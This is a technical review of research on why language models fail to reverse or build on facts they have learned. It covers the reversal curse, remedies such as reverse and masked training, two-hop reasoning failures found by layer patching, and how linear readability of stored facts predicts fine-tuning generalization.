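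Instructions showed the same pattern. After training on instructions that put the question before its answer, Llama models answered over 80% of the test questions correctly. When the instructions put the answer first ("Answer with this when you see that question"), the models answered less than 7% correctly, probably by chance.

The evidence for real facts is less conclusive. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent (for example, Mary Lee Pfeiffer for Tom Cruise) 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. However, the researchers asked the second question only about pairs that GPT-4 had supplied itself, and they could not check how often its pretraining text mentioned the parent first. Calderon and colleagues found a much smaller gap for GPT-5. But pretraining text states many real facts in both orders, so a small gap on real facts doesn't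 show that a model can reverse a fact it has read in only one order.

### Why next-token training stores one direction

A GPT-style model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so training on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more likely after "Alice". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this sentence does not directly train the model to predict "Alice" from a context that contains "Bob".

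This wouldn't matter if the weights held a single link that worked from either end. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show why a one-layer transformer doesn't form one. As in Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer model, a matrix holds the score that each word in the question gives to each possible answer. Suppose training covers two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, and always asks for the husband. With invented numbers, and leaving out the relation words, the matrix might look like this afterwards:

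| Answer | "Alice" in question | "Carol" in question | "Bob" in question | "Dan" in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dan | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A question about Bob's wife uses the "Bob" column, where Alice and Carol have the same score. Ma and colleagues prove that training on one direction always leaves the candidates tied. Berglund and colleagues measured such a tie in GPT-3, where the right name was no more likely than a random one.

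The proof covers a very simple model, in which every name has its own vector and attention never changes. But Geva and colleagues' account of recall in real transformers has a similar asymmetry. Training on the sentence about Alice adds "Bob" to what the model retrieves for her, without necessarily changing what it retrieves for Bob.

### Finding a person from a biography

The failure also occurs when a model learns facts in pretraining. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models from scratch on their invented biographies, which always start with the person's name. They then trained the models on ten kinds of reversed question about half of the people, such as who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton. On questions about the other half, accuracy was close to zero, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name.

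Larger models also failed. Mixing questions into the training from the start didn't help, and neither did rewording and reordering the biographies, although both methods had worked very well for ordinary questions.

Repeating the full name in every sentence made no difference, even though "Anya Briar Forger" then came right after "October 2, 1996", at the start of the next sentence. The name had already appeared by that point, so the model could probably predict it by copying, without linking it to the date. Accuracy improved only when some attributes came before the first mention of the name, as in a biography that opens with "The person was born on October 2, 1996".

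Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar asymmetry in GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, the model produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible, where it could write down a verse's number, subtract one and recite the verse at the new number. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents, or rewriting the documents to include reversed statements.

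### Training in both directions

One remedy is to train the model on the reverse prediction too. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama, which has a different training objective, scored 0%. A new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

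*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with two alternatives to examine what such methods change inside a model. The first was masked training, as in BERT, where the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The second works with GPT-style models and puts a copy of the sentence, with some words hidden, in front of the full sentence. For example, the model might be given "[hidden]'s husband is Bob" and then have to write "Alice's husband is Bob", so it has to predict "Alice" with "Bob" already in view.

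Many or most of the other facts appeared in both directions during training, but the test facts appeared only forwards. The last column of the table shows the results when neither method ever hid the first entity, such as "Alice".

| Data | Next-token training | Masked training | Hidden-copy training | Either alternative, first entity never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic entities | about 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
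| Nonsense words | about 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | about 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Seeing text on both sides is therefore not enough. The model has to practise predicting the very entity that the reversed question asks for.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then asked whether the successful models store a fact once, in a form that works in both directions, or store each direction separately. They recorded activations at the point where the model predicts the missing entity, and found that a fact and its reverse had quite different activations. They also trained a linear probe on differences between activations to distinguish a fact and its reverse from two separate facts. With hidden-copy training, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. With masked training, it mostly confused reversals with other facts about the same entity. They conclude that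 models trained with these apparent fixes store two entries for one fact.

The activations are only weak evidence for this. They partly reflect the answer the model is about to give, which is "Bob" in one direction and "Alice" in the other, so we should expect some distance between them even if both directions share a stored link. Coda-Forno and colleagues also acknowledge that their probe could have missed a nonlinear connection. The drop to 0% is stronger evidence, because a single link that worked both ways should have let the model answer at least some reversed questions without training on them.

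### Linking each name to itself

Ma and colleagues say that their own remedy needs no reversed training data. They add statements that connect each name with itself, which they call an "identity bridge". In their one-layer model, training tends towards a matrix with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that favours matrices whose rows and columns repeat a common pattern. In a simplified version with one couple and no relation words, training fixes three of the four scores and leaves x open:

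| Answer | "Alice" in question | "Bob" in question |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1, so the preference for a simple matrix fills in the missing link from Bob to Alice.

In practice, the bridge's effect depended on its wording. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights on 100 invented couples. Adding "The name of Alice is Alice" did not improve accuracy on reversed questions. Training the model to answer "Alice" when asked for the wife of Alice's husband, together with the name of each husband and repeated forward facts, raised accuracy on questions such as "The wife of Bob is?" from zero to about 50%.

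This is a real gain, achieved without any training question that names Bob and asks for his wife. But the model is trained to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, which comes close to reversed training. It can also answer these training questions by copying the name it is given. Early in training, it copied the name on nearly all the test questions, giving Bob as his own wife.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the length of the names. It was about 10% with three-token names, but nearly 100% when Ma and colleagues replaced the names with single-token numbers.

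### Names and the people behind them

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), Wang and Sun give a possible reason for the effect of names. They trained transformers with an ordinary architecture and objective on facts in which every entity had its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The training data included each fact and its reverse for one group of entities, but only one direction for another. On the missing reverses, the models' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.98. This score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first, and a right answer in second place counts as a half.

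Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with each token shared by ten entities. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%.

So a transformer trained to predict the next token can learn to reverse facts, at least with enough reversible examples and no names to decode. Coda-Forno and colleagues' next-token models failed to reverse facts even about synthetic entities, but Wang and Sun used more entities and trained for three million steps, which may explain the difference.

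Wang and Sun suggest that one of two problems with names is that the model represents the same person differently in different roles. For example, it forms its representation of Bob in the lower layers when he appears in the question, but in the upper layers when he is the answer. Nothing in the training makes the two representations match.

The other problem is interference between similar names. Suppose names a and b produce hidden activations α and β in one feed-forward layer. A training step with learning rate η then changes b's representation by

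Δb = −η‖β‖² · ∂L/∂b − η(αᵀβ) · ∂L/∂a

The first term is the change needed for b. The second comes from a and grows with αᵀβ, the overlap between the activations. Kaplan and colleagues found similar interference when training on invented places with realistic names damaged a model's knowledge of real cities.

To test this explanation, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of the tokens of its name. It could reverse many facts, but deeper versions did worse, and with 20 entities sharing each token, some scored close to zero. Adding a memory layer that kept the entities apart greatly improved the results. The same layer did not help a standard transformer, which fits their view that both problems need solving. Their design requires knowing in advance where each entity's representation is, and it assumes that every name refers to exactly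 one entity, so it does not yet solve the problem for ordinary text.

### The same facts in a prompt

A model that can't reverse a fact stored in its weights can often do so when the fact is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or putting the same dataset in the prompt. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents because the model handled very long prompts poorly. Each question had several possible answers, and the one the model gave the highest probability counted as its choice.

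The prompted model correctly answered nearly all the reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, while the fine-tuned model answered almost none. Guessing would have scored higher, since there were only four names to choose from. The fine-tuned model chose names that had been answers in its training data, whatever the question. This answer bias, similar to the one Kazemi and colleagues found in T5, could have hidden some weak knowledge of the reversed facts.

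Three other datasets used nonsense words, so that the model could not have met the facts before.

- **Comparisons**, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The prompt beat fine-tuning at reversing these too, but by less.
- **Syllogisms**, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", from which the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps because simple word associations sometimes lead to the right conclusion. The prompt did much better.
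- **A hierarchy of 110 categories** of animals and objects, copied from the real world but with every noun, verb and adjective replaced. The model read about it in 2,200 short articles and example questions.

Fine-tuning did better on the hierarchy. The fine-tuned model could reverse some of its facts, apparently because other facts supported the conclusion. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can use the second fact as further evidence that eagles are birds. Prompting still worked better overall, but neither method did well when the training data gave only a category's parent and the question asked for something that followed from it.

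Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason from its prompt to improve its fine-tuning data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset with one document and asked what followed from the two together. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences brought performance on the celebrity reversals close to that of prompting. It also improved results on the nonsense datasets, in many cases beyond what prompting achieved.

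Like EntiGraph, the method derives the consequences of facts before training and includes them in the training data. The fine-tuned model doesn't need to reverse a fact if its data already contains the reverse. This is useful to a developer, but it doesn't show whether the model has become any better at working out consequences that are missing from the data.

### Questions that need another step

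Many questions ask for something that depends on a stored fact, such as whether a person was born in an even month. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such questions on models that could recall nearly all birth dates and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned the models on questions about some people and tested them on questions about others. In some runs, the model wrote the relevant fact, such as "October", before the answer. In the second task in the table, each major had an arbitrary score, and the model had to say which of two people had the major with the higher score.

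| Task | People in training | Chance | Answer only | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Even or odd birth month | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Higher-scoring major | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

A model that could use its stored dates freely should not need thousands of examples to sort 12 months into even and odd. Once "October" is in the text, the model can easily treat the month as a new subject and recall whether it is even. Training models to write the fact before answering did little to improve their answers when they didn't write it first. Some models could give a full birth date but struggled to give the year alone, because the year always came after the month and day in the biographies.

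Questions that combine two newly taught facts are even harder. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models failed completely at these questions when they had learned the two facts from separate fine-tuning documents and could not write out their reasoning. Llama 3 8B answered some correctly when the two facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt.

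Models do sometimes draw conclusions from facts they learned in fine-tuning. Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) attribute this to "extractive structures" that a model builds during pretraining. In their account, some components store the new fact, others recall it, and others work out the consequence. If pretraining has already built the components that recall and process facts, fine-tuning only needs to store the new fact where those components can access it. Mehri and Schütze add that models draw such conclusions much better from some facts they can recall than from others.

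### Moving a fact to another layer

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, give evidence that a model can store a new fact in the wrong place for reasoning. They took facts from a biomedical database and an academic one. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer questions about at most 6% of these facts. They fine-tuned six models with LoRA on 1,000 of the facts at a time, each written as a simple question.

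Two of the biomedical facts were that an embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug Mecasermin targets this gene. A test question was which drug targets the genes expressed in an embryo. Answering it takes two steps, from the embryo to the gene and from the gene to the drug. After 50 passes, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 99.6% of the simple biomedical questions but only 12.4% of the two-step ones. Two smaller Qwen models and three Llama models, the largest with 8 billion weights, had a similar gap.

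The models did much better on questions that asked what two subjects have in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. Qwen-2.5-7B got 77.4% of these right. These questions are easier because the shared protein is also the answer to the simple question about each drug, so recalling either fact is enough.

To look for the missing knowledge, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching:

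1. They gave the fine-tuned model a two-step question and recorded the vector at the first entity ("embryo") after every layer.
2. They ran the same question again, but at one layer they replaced this vector with the one from another layer.
3. They let the model finish and checked its answer.
4. They repeated this for every pair of layers.

The replacement comes from the same model working on the same question, so it adds no outside information. Yet the share of two-step questions that Qwen-2.5-7B answered correctly rose from 12.4% to 50.4%.

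The copies that helped most went into the middle layers. Many of them came from late layers, which makes sense if the model finishes recalling the gene only after it has passed the layers that could have looked up the drug. Copying the late vector back lets those layers use the recalled gene. Copies from early layers also helped, which is harder to explain. Dai and colleagues take the results as evidence that fine-tuning stores new facts in early and late layers rather than in the middle layers, where the reasoning happens.

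The 50.4% is an upper limit. A question counted as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and the researchers needed to know that answer to find a pair that worked. Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, which makes 1,296 pairs, so some of its successes may be luck. As a check, the researchers tried vectors from unrelated questions. These raised the model's score only from 11.4% to 18.4%, compared with 54.2% for vectors from the same question. But the check kept each vector in its original layer, so it had 36 chances per question instead of 1,296.

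Other checks make it less likely that luck explains the whole gain. In a separate set of failed cases, copying the vector at the entity recovered 64% of the answers, compared with 14% at a random position. Vectors from the simple question about the same entity also worked, mostly between the same layers. Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to reason in writing raised its score to 39.0% without any copying.

### When reasoning catches up with memory

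To follow individual facts over time, Dai and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of a model for each question, on only the facts that question needed. With LoRA, Qwen-2.5-1.5B had memorised these facts after about 11 passes. After 30 passes, it could answer a third of the two-step questions. On average, those answers became reliable six passes after it had memorised the facts.

In Qwen-2.5-7B models that eventually succeeded, copying between at least one pair of layers already gave the right answer in 63% of cases when the model had just memorised the facts. Without copying, the model got only 5% right. As training continued, copying worked between more pairs of layers, until the model no longer needed it. In the failed cases, this spread stopped too early. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which becomes too small to change the weights much once the model answers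 the simple questions correctly.

These timings may not hold for normal fine-tuning, in which a model learns many facts at once. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model answered only 7.8% of the two-step questions correctly after learning 1,000 facts together, though that test was also scored more strictly.

Dai and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method. It adds a second term to the usual loss, so that the vector at the entity in a middle layer becomes more like the one in a late layer:

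L = L_task + λ · ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

The late vector is a fixed target, and λ sets the strength of the term. The middle layer is halfway through the model, and the late layer is three quarters of the way through. The method trains only on the simple questions and needs no copying afterwards. The table shows accuracy on the two-step biomedical questions with λ = 1.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the added term |
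|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

The models still memorised about 98% or more of the facts. Applying the term to the words just before the entity did not help, so its position matters. The effect seems to depend less on the choice of layers than the explanation suggests. In Qwen2.5-3B, making layer 18 more like the earlier layer 11 also raised accuracy, to 15.9%, although this moves information in the opposite direction. Even with the best settings, the models got more than four fifths of the two-step questions wrong.

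## Which stored facts new learning can build on

Dai and colleagues' models could recall newly taught facts but often failed to use them in a further step. Similarly, a model may recall two sets of facts from pretraining equally well, yet learn something new much more easily when it builds on one set than on the other. Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if they support such learning, and "inert" if the model can recall them but can't build on them in a given task. They argue that the difference depends on how simply the answer can be read from the model's vector for the subject.

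### Reading an answer from the subject's vector

In Geva and colleagues' account of recall, the subject's vector fills up with associated information, and later layers select the answer from it. That selection could be very complicated. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear step could stand in for it:

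output vector ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the subject's vector in a middle layer, and the model predicts the answer from the output vector. W and b are the same for every subject of a relation, so for "plays the instrument", the same matrix has to map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar". The researchers found W by measuring how small changes in the subject's vector affect the model's output and averaging the results over eight examples. The number β corrects for these effects because the method tends to underestimate them.

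The evaluation used two measures, faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of other subjects for which the formula predicts the same first token as the full model. Causality is the share of attempts in which running the formula backwards to edit a subject's vector changes the model's answer as intended. For example, an edit to Miles Davis's vector should make the model say that he plays the guitar.

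In GPT-J, faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of the 47 relations, but it stayed below 6% for company CEOs. The model still named 69 of the CEOs correctly, so a model can evidently recall facts that no such formula captures.

The formula can also find a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital of England is Oslo," and then had the model complete the same sentence. The model ranked the true answer first in 2% of these prompts, while the formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first in 54%.

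A low score may partly reflect the method used to measure it. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to match the model's answer probabilities and detected linear structure that the earlier method had missed (*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*). The amount of structure varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. They tested properties of sentences, such as tense, so their results don't show how much the scores for CEOs would change with this probe.

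### Why some relations are more linear

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the pretraining data. For about two dozen factual relations, they counted how often subjects and their answers appeared together. Each relation's average count correlated with causality at r = 0.82 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). Counts of the subjects or the answers alone correlated less strongly, at 0.66 and 0.59.

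Causality was consistently above 90% once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Early versions of the OLMo models followed the same pattern, so the number of appearances seems to matter more than the stage of training. However, some relations became linear below their model's threshold. Three models are also too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

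A star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included worked examples, but causality was only 44%. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes linear structure, because testing that would require pretraining models again on altered data.

The link to frequency looks weaker in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.46 between co-occurrence and faithfulness. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which concerns causality and uses a different kind of correlation.

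Rohweder and colleagues favour salience as the explanation. Without using the relation, they estimated what the model was likely to say about each subject after the neutral words "is known for". The higher this estimate ranked the model's answers for a relation, the more faithful the linear formula was, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The formula matched the model on 87.5% of countries' capitals, which tend to be salient, but on only 7.5% of people's fathers, who rarely are.

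The number of possible answers also matters. The formula can do well on a relation with few answers by eliminating the wrong ones, even when the right one isn't salient. It does badly on relations such as parents and CEOs, which have hundreds of nearly unique answers, almost regardless of salience.

### From Europe to crab

To test whether linear structure helps new learning, Mehri and Schütze built new relations out of old ones. A pretrained model already stores facts such as Paris being in Europe and Tokyo being in Asia. They assigned each continent a random animal, such as a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia, and fine-tuned the model on the animals of some places without mentioning continents or the rule. They could then test whether a model that had learned to pair Paris with the crab would also pair Munich with it.

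The training sentences described animal emblems in a made-up novel, so they made no false claims about the real Paris. Each fact appeared 20 times in each of four wordings. Training could change all the weights. By the end, every model gave the right animal for every training subject. The test used a fifth wording.

The researchers measured three things for each relation:

- **Linear readability**, which they call "Pre-linearity". Before fine-tuning, they took the model's vector for each subject, reduced it to 16 numbers and trained a linear probe to predict the original answer, such as "Europe". They scored the probe only on subjects it hadn't trained on, and subtracted the score for always giving the most common answer.
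- **Recall.** This is the original model's accuracy on prompts such as "Paris is located in", when it has to choose among the relation's answers.
- **Generalization.** This is the fine-tuned model's accuracy in giving the right animal to held-out subjects such as Munich.

All three scores give each answer equal weight, so a model can't do well just by getting the places on one large continent right. The probe never used the held-out subjects.

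A model might get Munich right in two ways. It could work out that the animal depends on the continent, recall that Munich is in Europe, and apply the rule, in which case generalization should depend mainly on recall. Or training could link "crab" directly to something the vectors of European places have in common, and then linear readability should matter more.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose each place has a vector of only two numbers. In relation A, the animal depends on whether the first number is positive. In relation B, the animal depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign. The model trains on the first two places.

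| Vector | In training? | Relation A | Relation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | crab | crab |
| (−1, 1) | yes | zebra | zebra |
| (1, −1) | no | crab | zebra |
| (−1, −1) | no | zebra | crab |

The training data is the same for both relations, and the simplest way to fit it is to use the first number. This gives the right animals for both held-out places in relation A and the wrong ones in relation B. More training places wouldn't let a linear rule solve B, because no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate its crabs from its zebras. A model with several layers could still compute B's answers and recall them perfectly.

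### Readability compared with recall

The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Some of the models were only pretrained, while others also had later training. The correlations below are across the 70 relations, and the ranges are across the 11 models.

| Relationship with generalization | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87–0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79–0.86 |
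| Linear readability, controlling for all four factors | 0.70–0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63–0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40–0.58 |

The four factors are recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining dataset. Controlling for a factor removes the part of each measure that the factor predicts. For one model, Mehri and Schütze also replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, places and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

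Recall still has some effect after controlling for readability, so the model may sometimes use the rule about continents. But most of its apparent effect seems to arise because relations that a model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable.

Readability and generalization measure similar things, which makes their high correlation less surprising. In both cases, a linear probe or the fine-tuned model learns to sort the same training subjects into the same groups, and is scored on how well it sorts other subjects. Changing "Europe" to "crab" doesn't change the groups. The informative result is that fine-tuning did best where a simple linear probe did, even though it could have used every layer of the model, including those that recall the continent.

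Neither measure proves that the model had stored each fact, since it may be able to guess a town's language from the spelling of the town's name. Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations about spelling for a related reason. For the remaining relations, a probe given only the names would be a useful comparison.

### Where the wrong animals come from

The models' errors give evidence about individual subjects. If a model labels Munich "zebra", for example, translating the label back gives "Asia". Mehri and Schütze translated all 37,571 errors on held-out subjects this way and checked which of several explanations predicted each wrong answer. When more than one did, they split the credit for that error equally among them.

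The probe's three highest-ranked answers produced a match for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 11.5% for the original model's top three. Some matches will be coincidences, especially if a model gives one animal too often. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors. This preserved any general preference for an animal but broke the link between answer and subject. After shuffling, the shares fell to 8.8% for the probe and 7.3% for the original model.

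The probe therefore did about 13 points better than coincidence, while the original model's answers did about 4 points better. This is fairly modest support for the idea that training attaches the new labels to structure already present in the subjects' vectors, because the probe's advantage over coincidence amounts to only about an eighth of the errors.

### Neither teaching nor extraction

When the model correctly answers that Munich goes with the crab, it combines its existing grouping of Munich with Paris and a newly learned link between that group and the crab. This isn't extraction, because the researchers chose the animal at random after pretraining, so the model can't have stored the answer then. It also isn't ordinary teaching, because the fine-tuning data never mentions Munich.

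This division explains how a little training can produce many new answers. One of the relations sorts 250 towns into five bands of latitude. If a model already groups the towns this way, it needs to learn only five new links, one from each band to an animal. Otherwise, it has to learn the animal for each town separately, and training on some towns doesn't help it with the rest.

Success on held-out places therefore shows only that the model had stored something that groups them, whereas in the biography experiments, success on held-out facts showed that it had stored the answers.

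Mehri and Schütze call this kind of inference "statistical generalization". A model trained on the facts that Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes in French should infer that French is her native language, even though the training text doesn't include that fact and the rule has exceptions. The results are consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's probes of the biography models and the extractive structures that Feng, Russell and Steinhardt describe.

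### Changing the vectors before fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze measured linear readability but did not change it, so some other property of a relation could affect both readability and generalization. In a related experiment, Yang and Park (2026) did change the vectors (*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*). They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

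Next, the researchers fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models, although they had all done about equally well in pretraining.

Yang and Park then trained two of the poor models to match a good model's internal vectors on ordinary pretraining text, and continued this training during fine-tuning. Their accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%. In another version of the experiment, adding each city's true coordinates to the vectors raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while adding shuffled coordinates had no effect.

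This is strong evidence that the structure of a model's vectors can determine how far fine-tuning generalizes, at least in this artificial setting. Copying vectors also helped in Pythia-160M, a small language model, where accuracy on two-step questions was 40.3%, compared with 25.6% when the model imitated its own earlier vectors. But this evidence doesn't establish that linear readability is the property that matters. A linear probe applied before fine-tuning only roughly predicted which models would do best, placing 7 of the best 15 in its top tenth. A more direct test would be to apply the vector-copying method to the animal relations while checking that recall of the continents stayed the same.

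The scoring also limits Mehri and Schütze's results, because it counts only the first token of an answer and makes the model choose among the relation's possible answers. A model that passes might answer differently if it could answer freely. The animals all have different first tokens, but the original answers may not, and the researchers merge any that share one. Rohweder and colleagues show that shared first tokens can mislead. In a dataset of people and the universities they attended, 29 of the 69 universities start with "University", so predicting that word is weak evidence that the model knows the right one.

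The design also requires at least five subjects for every answer, which excludes relations such as countries and their capitals, where almost every answer is unique. The largest model had 27 billion weights. A much larger model, or one that writes out its reasoning, might recall that Munich is in Europe and apply the rule. Recall could then matter more than it did here.
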